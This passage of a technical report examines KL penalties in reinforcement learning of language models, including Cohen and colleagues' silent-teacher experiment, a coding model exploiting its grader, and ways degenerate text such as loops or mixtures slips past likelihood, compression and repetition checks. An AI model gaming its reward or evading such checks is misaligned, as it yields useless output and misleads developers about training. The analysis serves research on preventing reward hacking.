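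*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the same sampler on harder problems, using Qwen3-4B-Base and α = 4. On 90 competition mathematics problems, the sampler gave no benefit, with an accuracy of 10.0%, compared with 10.0% for standard sampling and 11.1% for greedy search. On 30 newer problems, it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% and 13.3%. The share of replies that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Replies could run to 8,192 tokens, which left plenty of room for loops, and a base model may already be close to looping on problems that are too hard for it.

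### When high likelihood tracks correctness

A later paper also titled *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) states that sharpening assumes that, among candidate continuations of the same prompt, the more probable ones are more likely to be correct. This assumption is much narrower than the premise that the most probable texts of all are acceptable. It can hold for the few dozen replies a model ordinarily writes and fail for replies it almost never writes.

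The narrower claim fits reasoning problems because a correct line of argument often limits what can come next. Once a solution has the right equation, the next steps are nearly forced, so the model gives them high probability. A wrong turn may look just as plausible at first but leave the model unsure how to continue, so it spreads probability over many poor continuations, as with step B. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a small number of uncertain decision points. Sharpening would then help by changing a few important choices and leaving the rest of the text mostly unchanged.

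Rewarding likelihood also helps only if the reply with the highest reward is usually correct. He, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with the mean log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already gave, whether that answer was right or wrong. It changed a wrong answer to a right one in two cases and a right answer to a wrong one in the other.

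When the team trained the model on any one of six problems where the highest-scoring reply was mostly wrong, the model still learned to solve two problems outside its training. Becoming generally more decisive apparently helped on those two, where its confidence was a better guide to the right answer. Early gains on a benchmark are therefore an unreliable sign that the reward is sound, because they can appear even while training reinforces errors.

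For general requests, the link between likelihood and quality is much weaker, with correlations from −0.22 to 0.09 in Ichihara and colleagues' samples. A helpful reply to an open question can vary widely in wording and length, and few of its sentences follow necessarily from the ones before. The main exception is Karan and Du's result on AlpacaEval, which suggests that mild sharpening can improve general replies too, perhaps by removing the occasional improbable word that ruins a sample. Human ratings also rise with likelihood in the range where sharpening would have this effect.

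He, Zuo and colleagues propose a practical test of whether a model's confidence is a good guide for training. They briefly train the model with its own confidence as the reward and count the steps until it collapses. Models that took more steps to collapse also gained more from later training on correct answers.

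## Simple behaviour that a KL limit allows

A KL penalty keeps loops and other degenerate replies rare only if the base model assigns them little probability and they earn little extra reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that the first condition tends to fail for simple behaviour, because a model trained to imitate people is more likely to behave simply than people are. An optimiser can then switch to simple behaviour for a KL penalty that barely grows with the length of the text. Their main concern is dangerous behaviour by advanced agents, but in their experiment the behaviour that the limit allowed was an empty reply.

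### How imitation leaves room for behaviour nobody showed

The argument has four steps.

1. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator cannot be sure what the people it imitates would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take.
2. It is least able to rule out simple actions.
3. An optimiser can make such an action common, because the KL penalty depends on the imitator's probabilities and not on the people's.
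4. The behaviour that earns nearly the highest possible reward is often simple too, in the sense that a short program can describe it.

Suppose a company trains an imitator on its support staff's replies, and no customer has ever written in Latin. Two rules fit the records equally well: "answer helpfully", and "answer helpfully, but send an empty reply to anyone who writes in Latin". A careful imitator gives the second rule less weight because it is longer, but nothing in the records contradicts it. If the exception takes 20 bits to describe and each extra bit halves the weight, the second rule has about a millionth of the first rule's weight. An exception that requires one particular 500-word essay might take 5,000 bits, so it would have practically no weight.

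The third step depends on the direction of the divergence. Training an imitator keeps the people's divergence from the imitator small, and the penalty keeps the trained model's divergence from the imitator small. Neither limits the trained model's divergence from the people. If people never send an empty reply, and the imitator sends one 1% of the time but otherwise matches them, the people's divergence from the imitator is 0.01 nats. A trained model that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes sends empty replies.

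### The theorem

The formal version uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. It gives every predictor that a program can compute a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. The resulting imitator is ξ. Let *K*(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that describes *x*, and let *E* be an event that has never happened before, such as the first message in Latin.

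The theorem states that there is a constant *d* with the following property. Take any reward function *U*, any event *E* that happens for the first time after a history *h*, and any value *v* below the best achievable. Then some policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, achieves more than *v* and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \le \Delta \log 2, \qquad \Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d$$

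The divergence covers all the agent's remaining actions, whatever it goes on to observe. (The paper prints the looser limit Δ/log 2, but its proof gives the one above.)

The proof uses programs in the imitator's mixture that start following the policy π once *E* happens. Every program in the mixture has an altered copy that behaves identically until *E* happens, then searches for a policy worth more than *v* and follows it. The alteration adds at most Δ bits, so each copy has at least 2^−Δ of the original's prior weight. Until *E* happens, the copy and the original make the same predictions, so data can't change their relative weights. When *E* happens, the altered copies together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability π gives it, which limits the divergence to Δ log 2 nats.

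The amount of training data does not appear in the limit. More data makes it harder to find a simple event that has never happened, but only very slowly. Reaching a particular time step is always a new event, and some very late time steps, such as 10 to the power of 100, have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent can also copy the imitator until such an event occurs, which uses none of its KL allowance.

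The limit may still be large in absolute terms. The constant *d* covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditions, which could plausibly take hundreds or thousands of bits. At 1,000 bits, the limit is 693 nats, so the theorem does not show that a total limit of 10 or 20 nats would fail. The theorem matters more for agents that act for a long time, because 693 nats spread over 10 million actions is less than 0.0001 nats per action, which a developer could easily mistake for close imitation.

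The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it, and high reward is harmful only if the reward is flawed. Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which measures the largest difference in the probability of any event, would make the problem worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more common are those optimal for the flawed reward, even if the reference copies the people perfectly.

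### A teacher that stops talking

To test whether a real model behaves like this, the team used Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model then close to the state of the art. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

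Mixtral was also the reference model for the KL limit. The team first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not find a weight that worked. Once the agent found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore gave the agent a fixed KL allowance for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats. At each token, the agent chose how much of the remaining allowance to use.

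With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Silence raises the total score because silent exchanges are short, so more of them fit in a conversation. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 50 tokens and scores 0.9, while a silent one takes 8 tokens. A conversation has room for five ordinary exchanges, which total 4.5 points, or 32 silent ones, which total 16. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more exchanges.

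A KL limit of 10 nats was too low for the agent to make the change in spacing or stay silent reliably, but it still used nearly all of the 10 nats to make silence more likely, with moderate success. At both limits, most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The table gives the share of pairs in which it chose the first of the two teachers.

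| Teachers compared | First one better | First one more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Base model and 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Training under the limit thus made the teacher worse than the untrained model, and a looser limit made it worse still.

### A cost paid once

A trained model can keep producing empty lines with little added KL divergence, because the divergence at each token compares it with the base model given the text so far. The base model gives the first empty line a low probability, so that line uses up much of the allowance. After several empty lines, the base model also gives another one a high probability, and the divergence is close to zero. The same happens with loops. In the earlier example of a loop with 500 repeated tokens, the first copy of the phrase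 accounted for 15 nats and all the repetition for 5.

A change that the context does not reinforce, such as a persistent preference for unusual words, adds to the KL divergence each time it occurs. The table compares a hypothetical switch that adds 12 nats at the start and 0.001 nats per token afterwards with a change that adds 0.05 nats per token throughout.

| Length in tokens | One-time switch (nats) | Continuous change (nats) |
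|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12.3 | 12.8 |
| 512 | 12.5 | 25.6 |
| 10,000 | 22.0 | 500 |

A developer who monitors the average KL per token would see the switch's contribution fall from 0.048 to 0.002 nats as the text gets longer, although nearly all of the longer text is degenerate. The reward from the switch can keep growing. At a KL weight of 0.05, the penalty for 12 nats is 0.6 points. If each silent exchange earns 0.1 points more than an ordinary one, the extra reward equals the penalty after six exchanges.

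Cohen and colleagues tested the effect of length by training the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total allowance, which halved the allowance per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, although a smaller allowance per token might be expected to keep the teacher closer to the base model. The team concludes that developers should consider the total divergence over an episode, not the divergence per token.

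### How well the experiment supports the argument

The experiment confirms that an optimiser can shift a base model towards simple behaviour with a KL divergence of only a few nats. It is less certain that the base model overestimates how often people behave that way. Cohen and colleagues estimate that if an agent that is always silent stays within the 10-nat limit, the base model must be silent in at least one in *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, conversations. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent's behaviour is further from the training data than from the base model.

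This is a guess about the data, and it assumes that the agent is silent in nearly every conversation. If it were silent in only half of them, a limit of 10 nats would allow the behaviour even if its probability under the base model were as low as 5 in 10 billion, so the figure of 22,000 would not apply. The web also contains worksheets and templates with blank lines after each speaker's name. As with the blank form in the contamination argument, a base model could correctly predict more blank lines after several in a row, even though no real teacher talks like that. Either way, the limit permits the silence.

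The reward was also crude, and scoring empty replies at zero would have removed this exploit. But the KL limit is supposed to help when the designer has missed something, and here it did not. The agent's small size may also have mattered, since it had only one trainable layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations. Such a small network may find simple strategies partly because it cannot learn complicated ones.

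Cohen and colleagues state that they did not verify the fourth step, that near-optimal behaviour is simple because it is near-optimal. Silence was probably the best strategy for this reward, but it would have been simple under any reward. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayesian imitator, and the experiment involved no unprecedented event. In the abstract of the 2025 published version, Cohen and colleagues still consider current systems too weak to show the exact failure in the theorem. That judgement is more than a year old, and today's agents are far more capable than the one they trained.

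### Stronger penalties and other safeguards

A heavy enough KL penalty can stop an exploit, but it can also limit how much the model improves. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks learned to exploit the program that graded it, and under one prompt it did so 49.8% of the time. Raising the weight of the KL penalty suppressed the exploit, but accuracy then stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's under every prompt. Yoon and colleagues found the same trade-off when they raised the KL weight on instruction following, as Cohen and colleagues had earlier when they tried to tune a fixed penalty.

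Other recent work changes the reward or the training method. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to keep it from overestimating unfamiliar replies. With the original reward model, training went much better with a KL penalty than without one, but with the pessimistic model, it went better without. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises large gradients, which steers training towards solutions where small changes to the model make little difference. The paper reports that reward models tend to be more accurate there, and that the method beat a KL penalty in a range of language-model experiments. Neither approach relies on the base model to judge what is normal, so the argument about imitators does not apply to them directly. A pessimistic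 reward can still be wrong about a loop or an empty reply if its training data has nothing similar.

The KL penalty remains standard for learned rewards. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert presents it as part of the usual process but notes that best practices differ for rewards that a program can verify. Cohen and colleagues' statement that all leading language models are KL-regularised to a purely predictive model is therefore probably too broad now.

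### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose keeps the KL limit but changes the reference. It comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, who designed an imitator that deliberately underestimates probabilities. The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by how well they fit and keeps a top set. A model stays in this set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. For each action *x* after a history *h*, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any model in the set gives:

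$$\nu_\alpha(x\mid h) = \min_{\nu \,\in\, \text{top set}} \nu(x\mid h)$$

When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

If the true model μ of the demonstrator is in the top set, then $\nu_\alpha$ is never higher than μ. A lower reference probability means a larger divergence, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$$

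Any policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never do something, a policy with finite KL divergence from the demonstrator never does it either. An ordinary imitator applies the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" only to actions it has learned the demonstrator wouldn't take, whereas the pessimistic imitator rules out anything the demonstrator might not do.

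The 2021 paper illustrates the method with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent. At one point, models in the top set assigned one recommendation probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44. The true probability was 0.22, and the imitator used the lowest value, 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client left, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run. That was roughly 4% of the recommendations, because most steps didn't require one.

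The proven guarantee is far weaker than this result. It limits the sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking for help to

$$|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

where |*A*| is the number of possible actions and *w* is the prior weight of the true model. The true model stays in the top set with a probability of at least 1 − α/*w*, so α has to be well below *w*, which makes the limit grow with roughly the fourth power of 1/*w*. With the travel agent's 17 actions, an α of 10⁻¹⁴ and an equal prior weight for every model, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. That is finite, but it says nothing useful about a run of 32,768 steps.

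The method also has practical problems. The true demonstrator must be among the models considered, which is unrealistic for people, and a developer must choose α without knowing *w*. Someone must also be available to answer questions. Even slight disagreement adds up in long text. If the imitator has a 5% chance of asking for help at each token, it finishes a 100-token reply unaided only 0.6% of the time. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation for language models, so Cohen and colleagues could not test the remedy. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but are reluctant to endorse this where errors could be catastrophic.

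Pessimism also addresses only uncertainty about the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is the web, which contains loops, every plausible model will assign a probability close to 1 to a loop continuing, so the minimum of those probabilities will also be close to 1. To rule out loops, the imitator would have to learn from people who never write them.

Replying to Cohen and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, one commenter raised a different drawback. People might reasonably reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took steps they would not have taken themselves, the commenter pointed out, and a limit based on imitation would block those steps. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method could hold back superhuman performance. Another commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial images and suggested checking whether text looks normal in summary as well as token by token.

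In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) addressed the worry that an agent that asks for help might be safe but not very useful. Their agent asks a mentor for help when a measure of similarity shows that a situation is too far from anything it has seen. They proved that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of questions falls to zero, even when some mistakes are irreversible. The guarantee weakens quickly as situations vary along more dimensions. With *n* dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall in reward after *T* steps grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about 4 million times as many steps, and text varies along far more than ten dimensions.

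### Reference models that are too certain

The opposite fault also occurs. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots that learn from a reward while a KL penalty keeps them close to a model of expert demonstrations. For each situation, the model predicts an average action and a variance, which represents its uncertainty. The variance should grow in situations far from the demonstrations, but in neural networks trained in the usual way it shrank towards zero, so the model's predictions were most certain where it had the least data.

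The penalty then becomes enormous, because the divergence between two bell curves includes the term

$$\frac{(\mu_\pi - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_0$ are the average actions of the robot and the reference, and $\sigma_0^2$ is the reference's variance. If the averages differ by 0.5, this term is 12.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. The robot has to copy the reference's poor guesses in exactly the situations where it needs to learn something better.

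In a test with a robotic hand opening a door, Rudner and colleagues gave every reference the same average actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time, and changed only the variance. When the variances came from neural networks, including groups of networks, the trained robot succeeded at most 20% of the time. When they came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, the robot succeeded nearly every time. Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem. The Gaussian process took more computing time. On a running task with 15,000 data points, for instance, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

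Ensembles of networks failed, which is one reason to share Cohen and colleagues' caution about them, although Rudner and colleagues combined the networks' predictions instead of taking their minimum.

A KL penalty discourages a language model from starting a repetitive loop, but once the loop has started, it also discourages the model from leaving it. Before the loop starts, the base model gives it a small probability, which an optimiser can exploit. After that, the base model gives each repeated token a very high probability. If that probability is 0.99, a trained model that always continues the loop has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats at the next token, while one that always breaks off there has a divergence of 4.6 nats.

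## Other ways to measure whether text is familiar

A base model's log-likelihood measures how predictable a text is, which is a poor guide to whether a reward model can judge it. Some alternative measures compare the likelihood with a normal level or with a second model's likelihood, while others depend on repetition, meaning, or the data behind the reward. The test for each measure is whether bad text can score well on it and whether training could plausibly find that text.

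### A band on likelihood

A two-sided limit penalises text for being too probable as well as too improbable. One form is

$$\text{score}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\left|-\frac{1}{n}\log p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x) - \hat H(x)\right|$$

where $\hat H(x)$ is the average surprisal per token of ordinary replies to the prompt. CALIF, which largely preserved answer quality in Qwen3-1.7B, is a stepped version with a flat bonus inside the band. Either form catches a pure loop, whose surprisal is far below normal, and pure gibberish, whose surprisal is far above it.

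Because the limit applies to an average, a reply can meet it by mixing the two. Suppose ordinary replies average 1.5 nats per token, each token of a loop costs 0.05 nats, and each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 50,000 costs 10.8 nats. If a share *f* of the tokens is random, the reply has a normal average when

$$0.05\,(1-f) + 10.8\,f = 1.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \frac{1.45}{10.75} \approx 13.5\%$$

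A 500-token reply with about 433 looping tokens and 67 random ones therefore scores exactly like an ordinary answer.

This calculation is idealised. A random token interrupts the loop, so the next looping token probably has a negative log-probability above 0.05 nats. The figure of 10.8 is also a minimum, because the average for random tokens is higher whenever the model assigns some tokens a higher probability than others. Both effects lower the share of random tokens that the mixture needs, but they do not eliminate the gap.

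A longer reply doesn't help either. Nalisnick and colleagues show that, given enough data, their typicality test detects any unfamiliar source unless all of that source's typical outputs lie inside the model's typical set. This mixture's typical outputs do. They add that a model with higher entropy has a larger typical set, so the test misses more. By that reasoning, a band should be weakest on open-ended prompts, where degenerate text is also the biggest problem.

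Training is unlikely to produce this exact mixture, because looping adds no reward inside the band. Padding is a more realistic danger. When Qwen3-1.7B trained on constraints alone, its terse replies averaged 152 tokens and −5.91 nats per token. Adding about 460 looping tokens to such a reply would raise its mean to −1.5. If the padding broke no constraints, the reply would keep its constraint points and could also earn the bonus, still without answering the request.

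There is no sign that this happened. Yoon and colleagues report that 69.8% of the two-token sequences in CALIF's replies were distinct, close to the original model's 71.3%. But the bonus was small, and a stronger optimiser might exploit it.

A limit on the surprisal of each token would stop the random part. A maximum of 7 nats, for example, rejects any token with a probability below about 1 in 1,100, but it also rejects good replies that contain a rare name or an unexpected figure. A maximum probability for each token would not work because good writing contains many nearly certain tokens, such as the second half of a familiar name.

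A developer could instead apply the band to every stretch of 50 tokens. That would catch a reply whose first half loops and whose second half is gibberish, but a reply with 43 looping tokens and 7 random ones in each stretch would still pass, because each stretch averages about 1.56 nats per token. Averages also vary more over short stretches than over whole replies. If a good reply has ten stretches, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, it has a nearly 10% chance of failing at least one.

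Combining the two limits still allows a subtler exploit. Even with random tokens forbidden, a loop can reach the normal average if 29% of its tokens are permitted words with a surprisal of 5 nats each. Such a text might repeat one sentence with new names or numbers each time, much like the earlier example about battalions.

### Likelihood ratios

Another repair subtracts a second model's log-likelihood:

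$$S(x,y) = \log p_{\text{main}}(y\mid x) - \log p_{\text{back}}(y\mid x)$$

The background model should capture what makes text easy to predict in general, but little of what makes it a good answer. Whatever both models predict equally well then cancels out. Nalisnick and colleagues mention an image version by Ren and colleagues (2019), in which the background model represents perturbed copies of the original data. For text, the main model could be fine-tuned on good answers, and the background model could be the base model it was fine-tuned from.

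The table uses invented figures for two models that copy equally well.

| Reply | Main model (nats) | Background model (nats) | Ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer, 100 tokens | −150 | −190 | 40 |
| Loop, 510 tokens | −20 | −22 | 2 |
| Copyright notice, 60 tokens | −15.6 | −16 | 0.4 |

The likelihood ratio ranks the ordinary answer first, while a plain likelihood penalty ranks it last. Some evidence from text supports using the ratio. Li and colleagues used a mutual-information score to discourage dull chatbot replies, and it improved human ratings. That score is also a likelihood ratio, in which the background model ignores the user's message.

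The cancellation fails when one model copies better than the other. If the main model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.99 and the background model gives it 0.95, every repetition adds 0.041 nats to the ratio. After 1,000 tokens the loop has gained 41 nats, more than the ordinary answer's total score. This is a risk with a small background model, since the larger Pythia models became certain of a loop more quickly than the smallest one. Dividing by length removes this advantage, because the ordinary answer gains 0.4 nats per token and the loop gains only 0.041.

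Fine-tuning can also make a stock reply look distinctive. Suppose the base model gives a standard refusal a probability of 1 in 100 million, and fine-tuning raises it to 1 in 1,000. The refusal then has a ratio of 11.5 nats, or 1.15 nats per token if it is ten tokens long, which is nearly three times the ordinary answer's rate. The placeholder that Alpaca apparently learned from its training data would probably score well for the same reason. Empty replies should score worse. Based on the average probabilities that Yoshida and colleagues measured, an empty reply is less likely under Alpaca than under its base model, LLaMA-7B, which gives a ratio of about −1.8.

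The ratio's most serious weakness under optimisation is that it can reward gibberish. Both models give gibberish a tiny probability, but the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be large. A garbled text at −1,080 nats under the main model and −1,200 under the background model scores 120, three times as much as the ordinary answer. Training would favour texts to which the background model gives unusually low probability. A developer would therefore need to set a minimum likelihood as well as use the ratio.

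Choosing the background is also hard. Nalisnick and colleagues note that likelihood-ratio tests require an explicit alternative distribution, which is often difficult to specify. In reward learning, the relevant alternative is whatever text the optimiser discovers, so nobody can specify it in advance.

### Compressibility

Serrà and colleagues corrected an image's likelihood for its compressed size, with mixed results. The same correction for text would compare the bits per token that a general compressor needs with the model's surprisal. A good reply should take many bits per token to compress, since the compressor has no built-in knowledge of language, but have low surprisal under the model.

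Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind gzip, shows how this would work. It replaces a repeated sequence with a pointer to the earlier copy. In one common version, a match of length *L* found *D* tokens back takes

$$\log_2 L + \log_2 D + 1 \text{ bits}$$

and a token with no match takes $\log_2 |A| + 1$ bits, where |*A*| is the vocabulary size. With about 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, each unmatched token takes 18 bits. Sixteen new tokens therefore take 288 bits, but a copy of sixteen tokens from 32 positions back takes only 10.

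The next table applies the correction to the report's earlier examples. The compressor's figure for the ordinary answer is a guess that allows for a few repeated words.

| Reply | Compressor (bits per token) | Model (bits per token) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Random tokens | 18 | at least 17 | at most 1 |
| Empty reply | 18 | 13.3 | 4.7 |
| Ordinary answer | 15 | 2.2 | 12.8 |
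| "I don't know" | 18 | 1.1 | 16.9 |
| Copyright notice | 18 | 0.4 | 17.6 |

The correction handles loops, gibberish and empty replies well. But it ranks the stock answer and the copyright notice above the ordinary answer, because neither contains repetition. They are familiar because they appear in thousands of other documents, and a compressor that starts afresh on each reply has no data from those documents. Optimising for this difference would replace loops with boilerplate.

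### Penalties on repetition

Developers can also penalise repetition directly while a model writes. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, built such a method from the compression formula above. At each step, their program works out how much each possible next token would add to the compressed length. Leaving out terms that are the same for every token, the result is

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \log_2 |A| & \text{if the token is absent from the recent text} \\ \log_2 \delta & \text{if it last appeared } \delta \text{ positions back} \\ \log_2\!\left(1 + \dfrac{d-l-1}{l\,d}\right) - 1 & \text{if it extends a repeat of length } l \text{ from } d \text{ positions back} \end{cases}$$

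With a vocabulary of 128,000, a token absent from the recent text gets a value of 17, and one that last appeared 16 positions back gets 4. A token that extends a ten-token repeat from 20 positions back gets about −0.94. The program multiplies these values by 0.15 and adds the results to the model's logits, the raw scores that determine the next token's probabilities. It searches only the last 512 tokens, so older text has no effect.

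The team tested the penalty on two reasoning models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, using difficult science questions and competition mathematics and allowing answers of up to 24,000 tokens. The penalty effectively eliminated degenerate repetition without lowering accuracy, even with greedy search. It slowed the 32-billion-parameter model by 0.03%.

Two standard alternatives did worse. A repetition penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any token that has already appeared, left loops in up to about 4% of answers at low temperatures. A frequency penalty grows with each use of a token, and in long answers it eventually suppressed necessary words. It also caused a new failure in which the model repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then switched to repeating another.

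The Lempel-Ziv penalty probably works mostly by acting early, before a loop becomes nearly certain. The largest possible gap between two tokens is about 18, which becomes 2.7 after multiplication by 0.15, so the penalty changes their relative odds by a factor of at most about 15. If a loop's next token has a probability of 0.99 and every alternative is new, the penalty lowers that probability only to about 0.87, and greedy search would still choose it.

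Ginart and colleagues applied the method only while generating text from fixed models, and they acknowledge that it may interfere when a user asks for repetition, such as the letter "a" a hundred times. If the method were part of a reward, the model being trained could adapt to it. The model could avoid most matches by repeating the same idea in new words, which Duan and colleagues found often happens just before a loop already. It could also repeat a passage of more than about 550 tokens word for word without being caught, because the earlier copy would always lie outside the window. The method would also miss most stock answers and boilerplate, since they usually contain little repetition.

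### Similarity to other samples

Minimum-Bayes-risk decoding measures whether a reply is typical in meaning instead of in likelihood. A model writes *N* replies, and the program selects the one with the highest average similarity to all of them. Jinnai and colleagues added this average to the reward in best-of-N selection:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = r(x,y) + \frac{w}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} U(y, y_i)$$

Here *U* is the similarity between two replies and *w* is a weight. A separate model turned each reply into a vector, and *U* is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Two wordings of the same answer therefore count as nearly the same reply.

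The team proved that the reply with the highest average similarity also has the smallest Wasserstein distance to the samples. This distance is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, and moving probability between similar replies takes little effort.

They also checked whether average similarity identifies replies near the centre of the samples. Its correlation with distance from the centre was −0.57 when they described each vector by its two main components and −0.85 when they used ten. The second correlation is far stronger than the one for log-probability. This check is partly circular, because the same vectors determine both the similarity and the centre.

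In the selection tests, the combined score beat both plain best-of-N and similarity alone in most settings. The three reward models were weak, with rank correlations of only 0.32 to 0.40 with the stronger reward model used as the judge. Models trained on replies selected by the combined score also did better than models trained on plain best-of-N selections. The best weight ranged from 0.05 to 20, depending mostly on the reward model, but ten example prompts were enough to find a useful value. Comparing every pair among 128 replies takes 8,128 comparisons.

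Gibberish, empty replies and boilerplate on an unrelated subject should score poorly because they resemble few ordinary answers. It is harder to predict how a repetitive reply will score, because if it repeats a relevant sentence, its vector may be close to those of real answers.

Stock answers may even benefit from being scored by average similarity. Suppose someone asks for a book to read on holiday, and a model writes nine recommendations from different genres and one reply that the choice depends on the reader's taste. The recommendations have a similarity of 0.3 to one another, and the vague reply has a similarity of 0.6 to each of them. Counting each reply's similarity of 1 to itself, the vague reply averages 0.64 and a recommendation averages 0.40. At a weight of 20, the vague reply leads by 4.8 points because it is more similar to the recommendations than they are to one another,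 even though it is only one sample in ten. The published experiments don't test for this effect, so its size in practice is unknown.

Using the score only to select replies limits the damage, because the program can return only replies that the model has already written. Training on the same score would be riskier. If the comparison samples came from the model being trained, that model could reach perfect similarity by always writing the same thing, much as the self-confidence rewards led to collapse. Samples from a frozen model would prevent that, but the trained model could still learn to produce odd text whose vector falls near the centre.

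### Distance from the reward model's training data

A likelihood penalty measures how probable a text is under the base model, which was trained mostly on web pages. Repetitive text or a copyright notice may be common on the web but absent from the comparisons used to train the reward model, so measuring a text's distance from those comparisons makes sense.

One option uses the reward model's internal representation. Its last layer turns a reply into a vector *h*, from which the model computes the reward. A developer can record the average vector μ for the training replies and their covariance Σ, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance of a new reply is then

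$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

This measure counts a departure as larger when it is in a direction where the training replies vary little. For example, a shift of 2 units is one standard deviation in a direction with a variance of 4, but four standard deviations in a direction with a variance of 0.25.

The selective-generation study described earlier found that a score based on internal representations usefully supplemented perplexity on unfamiliar inputs. However, a distance computed from the reward model's representations has the same blind spots as the reward model. If the model gives a repetitive loop and a good answer the same vector, they get the same reward and the same distance. Optimisation favours replies that the reward model overrates, so it may well find such cases.

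*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the probability of each token in the comparison data. Its reward model keeps the language-modelling layer alongside the layer that outputs the reward. The model learns to predict both people's preferences and the next token in the training replies, so a single network gives both a reward and a probability $p_{\text{data}}$ for each token.

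Their training algorithm estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the future reward to expect after adding token *a* to the text *s*. The rule changes this estimate for tokens that the data does not support:

$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} \text{the usual estimate} & \text{if } p_{\text{data}}(a\mid s) > 0 \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$Q_{\min}$ is no higher than any possible value, so the policy learns to avoid unsupported tokens. A neural network almost never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the team treated tokens with a probability below 1 in 10,000 as unsupported. In theory, the method finds the best policy that uses only supported tokens. Like the pessimistic imitator, it rules out some behaviour entirely, whereas a KL penalty applies to every departure from the reference policy.

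### Evidence for the support rule

Dai and colleagues found direct evidence that rewards are less reliable on unfamiliar text. They collected replies written during ordinary reward training and compared each with the original model's reply to the same prompt, using a larger reward model trained on separate preference data in place of human judgment. Across three training runs, the smaller reward model picked the better reply 72% to 76% of the time when every token had support, and 58% to 62% of the time when at least one token did not.

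Unsupported replies became more common as training continued, so a disproportionate share of them came after the model had learned to exploit the reward. Unfamiliarity may therefore not explain the whole gap. Even on fully supported replies, the smaller reward model was wrong about a quarter of the time, and this method cannot prevent those errors.

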